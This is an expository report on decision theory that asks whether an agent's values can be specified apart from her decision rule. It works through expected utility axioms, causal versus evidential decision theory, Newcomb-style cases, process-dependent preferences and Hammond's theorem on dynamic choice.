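# Whether decision procedures and values should be separated in decision theory

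## How expected utility theory divides values from choice

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what will result. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The standard account of how agents ought to choose is expected utility theory, which grew out of work on gambling in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Under this theory, an agent should pick the option that does best on average, given what the agent believes and cares about.

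Expected utility theory puts almost no limits on what an agent cares about, so a miser and a philanthropist can both follow it. It takes as an input the agent's *values*, meaning what she ultimately cares about. A *decision rule* is a principle that picks out the rational option given her beliefs and values. *Separation* is the view that one can specify the values without mentioning how the agent chooses, and specify the rule without mentioning what she values. This view is harder to defend when people care about how they act as well as what they get, and when other people can predict how an agent will choose and treat her accordingly.

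A decision rule also differs from a *decision procedure*, the process an agent uses to make her choices. Someone can do what the rule requires out of habit, without calculating anything.

### Preferences, gambles and utility

In *Decision Theory*, Bradley (2014) considers a traveller who can take the bus or walk to an appointment. These are her two possible acts. A *state* is a way that features of the world outside her control could be, in this case heavy or light traffic. An *outcome* is the result of an act in a given state, such as arriving early or very late. Her *credences* are her degrees of belief in the states, from 0 to 1. Bradley sets her credence in heavy traffic at 0.5. He scores the bus at −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic, and walking at −1 in both. Weighted by her credences, the bus scores 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which is higher than −1, so she should take it.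 She should walk only if her credence in heavy traffic is above two thirds.

In general, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(s) × u(A, s)

where P(s) is the agent's credence in state s, u(A, s) is the utility of the outcome that A yields in that state, and the sum runs over all the states. The agent should choose an act with the highest total.

The scores of −2 and 1 look arbitrary, and few people could find such numbers by introspection. As Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, recounts, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way round this in 1944. They derived the numbers from *preferences*, which are comparisons between two options at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The ranking alone leaves it open whether Bangkok is nearly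 as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. So offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at three quarters, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. (For the same reason, the numbers do not support comparisons between people: a utility of 3/4 for one person and 3/4 for another need not mean that they are equally well off.)

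Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works for anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she ranks at least one as no worse than the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
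- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then swapping A for B as a prize in a larger lottery, and leaving the rest alone, does not make that lottery worse.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if some *utility function*, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, represents her as maximising expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The holiday method infers utilities by assuming that the agent already ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Someone who disliked risk itself might insist on a nine-in-ten chance of Cardiff before giving up Bangkok, without thinking any better of Bangkok as a place. This bears on separation because the method would record her dislike of risk as part of how much she values Bangkok.

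How much this matters depends on what utility is. Buchak distinguishes the view that utility is something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, from the view that it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. On the first view, values and the decision rule are separate, even if a single experiment cannot always distinguish them. On the second, there is no separate quantity for the rule to maximise, and "maximise expected utility" means only "have preferences that meet the axioms".

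### Which gamble goes with which act

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to lotteries whose probabilities are given. Most acts don't come with probabilities, and the theorem leaves open how an act generates a lottery. Leonard Savage partly addressed this gap in 1954. He treated an act as a function from states to outcomes, and showed that an agent whose preferences among acts meet his axioms has both a unique set of credences and a utility function. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, agents in his scheme have beliefs about states and desires about outcomes.

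This separation is very clean, but it requires the states to be independent of the act. Otherwise Savage could not use the same probabilities for every option. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes independence a general condition on an adequate table of acts and states. "Independent" can mean either that the act does not cause the state or that learning of the act is no evidence about the state. Usually a state that is independent in one sense is independent in the other. An exception arises when someone has predicted the act, because the agent cannot influence a past prediction, yet her act is excellent evidence of what it was.

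So it helps to pull apart three questions that a decision theory has to answer:

- The scoring question: how good is a given gamble?
- The supposition question: which gamble goes with each option? In other words, when the agent considers an option, what else should she imagine as different?
- The timing question: how should choices at different times fit together, for instance when a plan that looked best in the morning no longer looks best in the afternoon?

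Expected utility is a disputed answer to the question of how to score options. In a case devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Together these preferences violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each. No utility function makes both choices maximise expected utility. One can conclude either that these preferences are irrational or that a rational agent may care about how a gamble's utilities are distributed as well as their average.

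On the timing question, an agent might solve her problem again whenever she learns something, plan around what she expects her later self to do, or carry out her original plan regardless. Theorems link the answers to the three questions, but one can state each answer without the others.

The supposition question is where causal and evidential decision theory disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* writes the quantity in dispute as P(S if A), the probability of a state if one performs an act. Put into the formula for expected utility, this gives

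EU(A) = Σ P(s if A) × u(A, s)

and a *supposition rule* fixes what the "if" means.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(s | A) × u(A, s)

Here P(s | A) is P(s and A) divided by P(A), the credence the agent should have in s on learning that she will do A. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) puts a counterfactual in its place:

EU(A) = Σ P(A □→ s) × u(A, s)

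The expression A □→ s means "if I were to do A, s would be the case", where the agent holds fixed everything her act cannot affect, including the whole past. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes EDT as favouring the act that is "the best indication of a good outcome", and CDT as favouring the act that tends to bring one about.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses an example to distinguish learning what an agent did from supposing she had acted differently. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If an observer learns that she took the $1, he should suspect that she had a good reason; perhaps someone nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she took the $100, he should conclude that she would have been poorer had she taken the $1 instead. Causal decision theorists hold that agents should use the second kind of reasoning to choose.

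The usual argument against EDT is the smoking lesion. In this thought experiment, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An agent who follows CDT smokes. An agent who follows EDT may give up the pleasure because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining doesn't reduce her risk of cancer. The argument is weaker than it looks, because an agent who has already noticed her craving learns nothing more about the lesion from lighting a cigarette. She may therefore smoke even if she follows EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT on other grounds, call the problem badly confused and recommend dropping it.

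### Joyce's claim

James Joyce wrote in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, that decision theories "should not be seen as offering competing theories of value". On his account, they differ over the standpoint of belief from which an agent should assess her acts. He supported this claim with what Buchak describes as a unified representation theorem for causal and evidential expected utility, which covers both theories and leaves the supposition rule open. Two agents could therefore agree on every fact about the actual world, assign the same utility to every outcome, and still choose differently because one conditions on her act and the other considers what it would cause.

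The claim holds for outcomes but needs more care for acts. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that under EDT an act's expected utility equals the act's own utility, meaning how desirable it is that the agent performs it. An evidentialist can therefore hold that rational people choose the most desirable act available, whereas a causalist has to accept that a rational agent will sometimes choose a less desirable act over a more desirable one. The two disagree about how desirability bears on choice even when they agree about how desirable everything is.

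### What separation could mean

Joyce's claim supports one version of separation and has no bearing on others. The literature has no settled list of versions, and the three-way division and labels below are original to this report.

*Free pairing* is the thesis that any values can go with any decision rule. The formulas for CDT and EDT both include a utility function, and neither restricts what goes into it, which is a strong point in favour of free pairing. The values must still have the right structure. Someone who would not accept the slightest additional risk of death for $10 violates continuity, and no ordinary utility function represents her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the same person would probably cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. That may well be true of most people, but it addresses whether anyone really has such values and does not show that they would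 be incoherent.

*Indifference to history* is the thesis that an outcome's worth does not depend on how the agent reached it. Savage imposes a related condition, which Bradley, following Binmore, calls Aesop's principle. It requires that the desirability of an outcome not vary with the state in which it occurs or with the agent's beliefs. But Savage also took an outcome to include everything the agent cares about, as Buchak notes. If she cares whether she got $1,000 by lying, then "$1,000 by lying" and "$1,000 honestly" are two outcomes, and the formula can give them different utilities. An agent can therefore reject indifference to history and keep free pairing, though this requires a longer list of outcomes.

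*Neutral justification* is the thesis that one can defend a decision rule without appeal to any particular values. The classic arguments for the axioms try to provide such a defense. Someone with cyclical preferences, who will trade A for B, B for C, and then pay to trade C back for A, ends up where she began with less money, whatever A, B and C are. Arguments that compare rules by their results are harder to keep neutral. Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory by arguing that agents who follow it get more of what they want. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that which agents do better depends on their environment, on the measure of success, and on what they care about. If he is right that it depends on what they care about, free pairing could be true while neutral justification is false. An agent could combine her values with a given rule, but whether she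 had good reason to adopt the rule would depend on those values.

### Four test cases

Four problems illustrate what is at stake. In each, the agent cares only about her own payoff, and someone else's behaviour either matches hers or depends on a forecast of it.

In the *prisoner's dilemma with a twin*, which Schwarz sets out, the police have arrested Twinky and her clone. Each must confess or stay silent without knowing what the other does. Twinky's own sentence is as follows:

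| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1 year | 10 years |
| Twinky confesses | 0 years | 5 years |

Confessing is *dominant* for Twinky because it gets her less time whatever the clone does (0 years instead of 1 if the clone stays silent, and 5 instead of 10 if the clone confesses). The same is true for the clone. The only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which neither can gain by changing only her own choice, is for both to confess. If both stayed silent, either could gain by confessing instead. Yet they each serve 5 years if both confess, and would serve only 1 if both stayed silent.

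An agent who follows CDT confesses. Let p be her credence that the clone stays silent. Since her act has no influence on the clone, p is the same whichever option she considers. Her expected sentence is 10 − 9p years if she stays silent and 5 − 5p years if she confesses, so confessing is better by at least a year for every value of p. An agent who follows EDT takes into account that the clone thinks as she does. If she is certain that they will choose alike, she expects one year if she stays silent and five if she confesses, so she stays silent. She does the same without certainty, as long as she thinks the probability that the clone's choice matches hers is above 5/7, or about 71%.

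*Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969, has the same structure. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted one-boxing.

For EDT the sums are:

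- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT takes one box, and would do so with any predictor right more than 50.05% of the time. An agent who follows CDT reasons that the million is either there or not, and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. She therefore takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000. Causal decision theorists accept this but reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Opinion remains split. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that Newcomb cases support CDT, that examples due to Arif Ahmed support EDT, and that getting both right requires a new theory.

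In these two problems, the agent has to choose before she finds out what the other party did. In the remaining two, she already knows, and CDT and EDT agree.

In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. Death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver cannot enforce the promise, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the hitchhiker will keep it, and leaves behind anyone she expects to cheat. Once the hitchhiker is in the city, paying only loses her $1,000, so under CDT she should not pay. Paying is also bad news, given that she is already safe, so she should not pay under EDT either. But if she can foresee in the desert that she will not pay, she cannot honestly promise to, and the driver will probably detect this and leave her behind.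 If the 99% accuracy applies equally to honest and dishonest promises, hitchhikers who would pay lose the equivalent of $10,990 on average, from a 99% chance of paying $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying in the desert. Those who would not pay lose the equivalent of $990,000 on average.

In *blackmail*, someone holds damaging information about the agent. Paying for his silence would lower her utility by 10, and exposure would lower it by 100. Exposure would also hurt the blackmailer, so he makes the threat only if he predicts that she will pay, and his predictions are 99% accurate. Exposure follows automatically if she refuses, so he cannot be bluffing. Once he has made the threat, CDT and EDT both favour paying, since losing 10 is better than losing 100. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, favours refusing, just as it favours staying silent in the twin case, one-boxing,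 and paying the driver.

Agents who would pay receive the threat 99% of the time and lose 9.9 on average, while agents who would refuse receive it only when the blackmailer errs and lose 1 on average. An agent who follows CDT or EDT can calculate this, so before the blackmailer makes his prediction, she would pay for a way to bind herself to refuse. If she can't bind herself and the threat comes, she pays the blackmailer.

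## Whether the way an outcome comes about is part of its value

Savage let an outcome include everything the agent cares about, and people often care how they came to have something as well as what they have. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen argues that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. He calls the result alone a *culmination outcome*, such as who has which piece of fruit at the end. A *comprehensive outcome* is the result together with the process that led to it.

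In Amartya Sen's best-known example, a fruit basket goes round a dinner table. A guest takes an apple if the basket holds two, but takes nothing if it holds only one, because she doesn't want to be the person who took the last apple. She might happily eat that apple if the host put it on her plate. Her choices look inconsistent if the only outcomes are "apple" and "no apple", but they make sense if "took the last apple" is a separate outcome.

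In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) discuss Sen's version with cake. Call three slices x, y and z, from smallest to largest. A polite eater takes y when offered all three, but x when offered only x and y. This violates the *contraction property*: if someone chooses y from a larger menu, she should still choose it from a smaller menu that contains it. Anyone who chooses by ranking the slices satisfies this property, so no ranking of the slices can describe her choices, but a ranking that puts "second-largest slice on offer" on top can.

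Some violations of this kind don't show that a person cares about the process. Sen also imagines a person who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays away if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns something about her host from the longer menu, so she could choose this way even if she cared only about the company she keeps.

A model can also place politeness in the decision procedure rather than in the outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin describe a model by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura in which a norm first removes the forbidden options and the agent then picks the best of what remains. If the norm forbids the largest slice, the eater picks y when x and y remain, and x when only x remains. She simply prefers more cake, and her politeness comes from the norm. Her choices are the same as when politeness is part of the outcomes, so they cannot by themselves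 show whether politeness is one of her values or part of her rule.

### A coin toss for one treat

In 1967, Peter Diamond used a case involving chance to object to John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which assumes that a ranking of social outcomes should satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, retells the case with a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a fair coin to decide than do either.

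| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abigail | Abigail has it | Abigail has it |
| Toss for it | Abigail has it | Benjamin has it |

Suppose the outcomes specify only who gets the treat. Since the mother is indifferent between them, they have the same utility, say 1. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as giving the treat to Abigail. The average of two equal numbers is always that number, so no utility function over these outcomes that reflects her indifference makes the toss better.

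The mother violates the independence axiom. "Benjamin has it" is at least as good as "Abigail has it", so replacing Abigail with Benjamin as the prize for heads should not make the lottery worse. But Benjamin is then certain to get the treat, which she thinks is worse than tossing the coin.

The outcomes can also include how the child got the treat. Suppose "Abigail has it because her mother picked her" and the matching outcome for Benjamin each have a utility of 1, while "Abigail won it in a fair toss" and its match each have a utility of 1.2. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2, and giving the treat away directly has a utility of 1, so the mother maximises expected utility by tossing. Her preference no longer conflicts with independence, because replacing Abigail's prize in the toss with Benjamin's now yields "Benjamin won it in a fair toss" for certain,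 which also has a utility of 1.2.

That last lottery is impossible, though, because a toss that Benjamin is certain to win isn't fair. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every lottery on her outcomes, including impossible ones like this. Savage's theorem has a similar requirement, which John Broome named the rectangular field assumption. Richer outcomes therefore create a technical problem. Either the mother has preferences about gambles that could not exist, or her utilities need a different foundation, such as Richard Jeffrey's theory, which doesn't make this assumption.

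There is still a natural case for redescribing the outcomes. The textbook chapter *Separability* derives it from a theorem that Gérard Debreu proved in 1960. In the theorem, each option is a list of the things that matter about it. If someone's preferences over the lists are complete and transitive, and at least three items matter to her, then she can score a list by adding up scores for its items if and only if her preferences are *strongly separable*. That means her ranking of two lists never depends on the items they share. With two items, as in the coin toss, a slightly different condition gives the same result. Expected utility is a sum of this kind, with one item for each state.

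Someone who likes a glass of wine now and then, but not every day, has non-separable preferences over days. Few people would call her irrational. The chapter suggests that the list is incomplete, because she wants variety as well as wine. Similarly, the mother wants a child to have a treat, but she also wants fairness.

### The dilemma

This diagnosis is available for every violation of the axioms, which gives rise to a dilemma for separation:

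1. Saying that an agent has values on the one hand and a rule for choosing on the other is informative only if, given her values, the rule excludes some choices.
2. Either outcomes may include the procedure that produced them, or they may not.
3. If they may, then some utility function makes almost any behaviour come out as maximising expected utility.
4. If they may not, then the mother and the dinner guest are irrational.
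5. The mother and the dinner guest are not irrational.

It follows that outcomes may include the procedure, and that separation tells us very little.

The argument for the third premise is that any pattern of behaviour maximises utility if we describe each outcome as "did this in that situation" and assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent in fact does and 0 to everything else. Amos Tversky concluded in 1975, in a passage that Baccelli and Mongin quote, that without constraints on how to interpret outcomes, the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

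Describing outcomes more finely can remove apparent violations of transitivity, just as it can for independence. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, which Maurice can break by distinguishing "home, having turned down Rome" from "home, having turned down the mountains". The same move defends the trader in the money pump, who pays to get back to A after trading it away. The argument that she has lost out works only if A at the end is the same outcome as A at the start.

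Some people would reject the fifth premise and say that the mother's only good reasons to toss the coin are its ordinary effects, such as preventing quarrels and resentment. This probably explains many real tosses. But many people would still think tossing was fairer even if the children would never find out how she decided, and it's hard to see what mistake in reasoning they are making.

The third premise is more vulnerable. It shows that one can always find a utility function after the fact, but not that a utility function, once fixed, permits everything. If the mother scores a fair toss at 1.2, she should give up 0.1 in utility to hold one, but not 0.3, and her preference for tosses should show up in similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this kind of constraint, on which the right description of someone's preferences balances simplicity against fit with her preferences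 as a whole. It also mentions a more relaxed response, which is to accept that the theory cannot be used to show that anyone is irrational, and to use it to organise what we know about people's beliefs and desires. On that view, separation is a way of describing agents, and there is little it could be right or wrong about.

Carrying a redescription through is also harder than the charge of emptiness suggests. A popular explanation of Allais's case is that winning nothing hurts more if you turned down a certain prize. Baccelli and Mongin test this on his original figures, in millions of francs. In one choice, a certain 100 competes with a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, an 11% chance of 100 competes with a 10% chance of 500. Imagine that the prizes depend on a draw from 100 numbered balls. On 89 of the balls the two gambles in each choice pay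 the same amount, so there is nothing to regret. On the remaining 11 balls, the possible regrets are the same in both choices. An agent who consistently minimises regret will therefore take the safer gamble both times or the riskier gamble both times, which is not what Allais's subjects do. (One theory of regret avoids this result by assuming that the competing gambles depend on separate draws.)

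Disappointment, which compares a prize with what the agent expected from the gamble she chose, does better. The riskier gamble pays 139 on average in the first choice and 50 in the second, so winning nothing is a bigger let-down in the first. This reproduces Allais's pattern, but the pattern violates Savage's counterpart of independence as long as outcomes are sums of money. If the outcomes include the let-down, the gambles no longer share the outcomes that the principle was supposed to cancel. Baccelli and Mongin object that the principle then holds only because it never applies. They make the same objection to the redescriptions of the cake and tea cases.

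### Broome's limit

Broome answers the dilemma by allowing outcomes to include the procedure, but he counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Winning a treat fairly differs from getting it as a favourite, and that difference can justify a preference, so the mother is not irrational. Maurice's preferences are rational only if staying at home really would be cowardly and that is something to mind. Otherwise, staying at home is the same outcome in both comparisons and his preferences are irrational.

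Some limit of this kind looks unavoidable. In an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. Most also prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 die. These are the same two options described differently. If "200 of the 600 live" and "400 of the 600 die" could count as different outcomes, nothing would be wrong with reversing one's preference. Almost nobody thinks this difference in wording is worth caring about.

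But "worth caring about" is a judgment of value, and expected utility theory was supposed to take values as given. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, sets out his version of the problem. We must already know which preferences are rational to apply Broome's principle, so we can't use it to build a theory of which preferences are rational.

Baccelli and Mongin trace the trouble with Broome's principle to the word "rational". In a thin sense, preferences are rational if they are consistent with one another. The principle then excludes very little, because we can nearly always make someone's preferences consistent by supposing she has another one. In a thick sense, her desires must also be justifiable. The principle then excludes more, but we have to decide whether politeness is appropriate at this particular dinner. I think the principle needs the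 thick sense, and Broome has argued elsewhere that anyone who refuses to judge preferences between outcomes will end up with consistency requirements without content.

James Dreier proposed using the agent's actual preferences instead, so that outcomes are different if and only if she prefers one to the other. This avoids a flaw in Broome's version, which is that a good reason for someone's choice may not be her reason. A guest who takes the smaller slice because she misjudged the sizes isn't being polite, even if there is a norm of politeness. Dreier's test requires no outside judgment of value, but it does require evidence about what the agent distinguishes, and he suggests asking her. That would work with the dinner guest. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it would work with someone in Allais's case, who may say that she feared regret without agreeing to any particular list of outcomes. Under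 Dreier's test, a person who sincerely cares whether a report mentions the living or the dead also counts as consistent.

### Nozick's symbolic utility

Robert Nozick took another route in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), giving acts a weight of their own. An act can stand for something beyond its results. Someone trying to give up smoking may treat this one cigarette as standing for all the others, and refuse it although a single cigarette would do her almost no harm. Nozick calls the value that an act takes on in this way its *symbolic utility*, and adds it to the quantities that CDT and EDT maximise:

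DV(A) = w₁ × CEU(A) + w₂ × EEU(A) + w₃ × SU(A)

DV is the act's *decision value*, CEU and EEU are its causal and evidential expected utilities, and SU is its symbolic utility. The first two weights represent the agent's confidence in causal and evidential reasoning.

Twinky, for example, must confess or stay silent. She thinks her clone is equally likely to do either, but is certain that they will choose alike. Silence lengthens her expected sentence by three years on the causal calculation (5.5 years rather than 2.5) but shortens it by four on the evidential one (1 year rather than 5). Suppose the causal, evidential and symbolic values have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and she values the loyalty that silence stands for as much as s years of freedom. The net advantage of silence is then 0.6 × (−3) + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × s, or 0.2s − 1, so she stays silent if s is more than 5.

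One could avoid the extra term by describing the outcomes more fully, so that "stood by my clone" is part of both outcomes of silence. The two approaches can give different values when chance is involved. If loyalty is part of an outcome, a device that keeps Twinky silent half the time gives her half the value of loyalty. Nozick denied that symbolic utility follows the expected utility formula, so leaving her loyalty to a device might be worth nothing to her. He thought this departure from the formula might explain some violations of the axioms, including Allais's.

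His proposal makes values and decision rule harder to separate, because a single sum includes both what the agent cares about and how far she trusts CDT. It also faces the dilemma. An act can symbolize almost anything to someone, so symbolic utility needs a limit as much as redescribed outcomes do.

### Which separation survives

Indifference to history is the thesis that fails most clearly. The mother values the same culmination outcome differently depending on how it comes about, and nothing is evidently wrong with her for doing so. Counting the history as part of the outcome would preserve the thesis's wording, but it would also make the thesis true by definition.

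Free pairing does much better. A mother who assigns a fair toss a value of 1.2 can follow either CDT or EDT. Broome's limit excludes some values, but it does so for followers of both theories. Some values still don't fit, such as an absolute prohibition on killing an innocent person, which violates continuity. Because nearly every act carries a tiny chance of killing someone, an agent who put avoiding that chance above everything else would hardly consider anything else.

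Even where values and decision rules can be combined freely, the choice of what to include in each is partly a matter of convenience. In Allais's case, Buchak's own theory changes the rule rather than the utility of winning nothing, so that an outcome's contribution to a gamble depends on what else the gamble might yield. Schwarz prefers to keep the simple rule and constrain the utility function, and notes that Richard Pettigrew has recast Buchak's model in this form.

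Whether the axioms can be justified neutrally depends on which limit one accepts. Under Dreier's test, arguments for the axioms rely only on what the agent already cares about, but she can answer them by sincerely caring about more. Broome's test rules out that answer, but the arguments then rely on a view about what is worth caring about. Arguments from choices over time face a similar difficulty. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if an agent's ends include attitudes to gambles, these arguments cannot show that she is irrational. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports Machina's objection that they assume a version of the disputed separability, which Peter Hammond called consequentialism.

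So one can't always specify an agent's values without mentioning how she chooses, because describing the mother's values requires mentioning coin tosses. But one can still specify an agent's values without mentioning the rule by which she assesses her options. Tossing a coin is one of the mother's options, which CDT and EDT can both assess, whereas her use of CDT or EDT is not another option in the same decision table.

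## Plans, unreached possibilities and consistency over time

A decision table describes a single choice. People often make several in a row and learn something in between, so they need a way to relate their plans to their later choices. Most decision theorists assume that an agent should consider only what can still happen. If she might have won a prize this morning but didn't, she should choose as though that possibility had never existed. Together with a few other assumptions, this seemingly obvious one leads to expected utility theory and conflicts with the choices most people make in Allais's case.

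### Allais's choices as a tree

Suppose an agent draws one of 100 tickets. On 89 of them, she gets a fixed prize and has nothing to decide. On the other 11, she reaches a choice point, where she can take $1 million or gamble on a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. In the rich version of the problem the fixed prize is also $1 million, and in the poor version it is nothing. Before the draw, her plans give her these chances:

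| | Plan to take the million | Plan to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Rich version | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Poor version | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

These are Allais's two choices in dollars. An agent with the usual preferences plans to take the million in the rich version and to gamble in the poor one. But once she reaches the choice point, she has the same two options in both versions. If she considers only what can still happen, she will choose the same way in both and so abandon one of her plans.

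An agent who maximises expected utility can't get into this position. In either version, the expected utility of a plan is

0.89 × u(fixed prize) + 0.11 × (expected utility of her choice at the choice point)

The first term is the same for both plans, so the better plan always ends with the option that looks better at the choice point.

Lara Buchak's rule, which she published in 2013, permits Allais's preferences. It adds a *risk function* r, which turns probabilities into weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this function as the agent's willingness to trade chances of something good for risks of something bad. If a gamble's outcomes, from worst to best, are x₁ to xₙ, its risk-weighted expected utility is

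REU = u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent is certain to get at least the worst outcome, so its utility counts in full. Each improvement on it is weighted by r(p), where p is her chance of doing at least that well. The function r never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she gives less weight to improvements she might not get, which makes her cautious.

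Take an agent with r(p) = p² who assigns nothing a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of 1.5. Her scores are:

| | Take the million | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Rich version, before the draw | 1 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 0.5 = 0.985 |
| Poor version, before the draw | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 | 0.1² × 1.5 = 0.015 |
| At the choice point, ignoring the fixed prize | 1 | (10/11)² × 1.5 = 1.24 |

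She has Allais's preferences before the draw. At the choice point she would rather gamble, which conflicts with her plan in the rich version, where she had planned to take the million. Her r and u have stayed the same, and her beliefs have changed only because she now knows that she drew one of the 11 tickets.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Suppose the agent in the rich version can pay $1,000 before the draw to bind herself to taking the million. Whether she pays depends on how she treats her own future choices.

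- A *naive* agent assumes that she can carry out any plan that now looks best. She expects to take the million without paying for help, so she keeps her $1,000. When she reaches the choice point she calculates afresh and gambles.
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts what she will want later and plans around it. She foresees that she would gamble, which she now thinks is worse than taking the million. She therefore pays, and ends up with $999,000 for certain.
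- A *resolute* agent carries out her plan although a fresh calculation would now favour something else. She keeps her $1,000, takes the million if she reaches the choice point, and ends up with $1 million for certain.

The traditional example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and still sail home. A naive Ulysses sets out to sail past them untied and never leaves their island. A sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast. Sailing past untied would be better still, but he predicts that he would stop. Ulysses's trouble can be blamed on the sirens, however, because they change what he wants. In Allais's case, nothing changes what the agent wants.

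She can lose money whether she is naive or sophisticated. Suppose she is naive and starts out bound to gamble. She would pay $1,000 before the draw to switch to the million, and if she reached the choice point she would pay another $1,000 to switch back. Whichever ticket she drew and however the gamble turned out, she would have less money than if she had refused both trades. A sophisticated agent would foresee the second trade and refuse the first. But when she pays to bind herself, she always gets $999,000, and she could always have had $1 million by keeping her money and sticking to her plan.

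### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of conflict into an argument for expected utility. Isaac Levi notes that Hammond's 1988 paper opens by describing it as an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" that acts are valued by their consequences. Hammond's theorem concerns a *behaviour rule*, which identifies the acceptable options at every choice point in a decision tree. The theorem has three main premises:

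1. The rule covers every finite tree that one can build from the given consequences, as long as every chance branch has a probability above zero.
2. The agent's behaviour at a choice point is the same whether the rest of the tree stands alone or forms part of a larger tree.
3. If the same consequences are achievable in two trees, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, whatever the shape of the trees.

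Hammond called the third premise *consequentialism*, which is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. He showed that these premises imply that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that they satisfy the independence axiom and a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for events without given probabilities. If the agent's preferences are also continuous, she maximises expected utility given any event she might learn of. Hammond needed further assumptions to get one utility function and one set of credences that cover all events. One of these assumptions is that the value of a consequence does not depend on the state in which it occurs.

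The Allais tree shows where independence comes from. Under the second premise, the agent makes the same choice in the rich version, in the poor version, and when she faces that choice on its own. Under the third, choosing at that point must lead to the same results as choosing a complete plan before the draw. So in both versions she must rank the two plans as she ranks the two options on their own, which rules out Allais's preferences.

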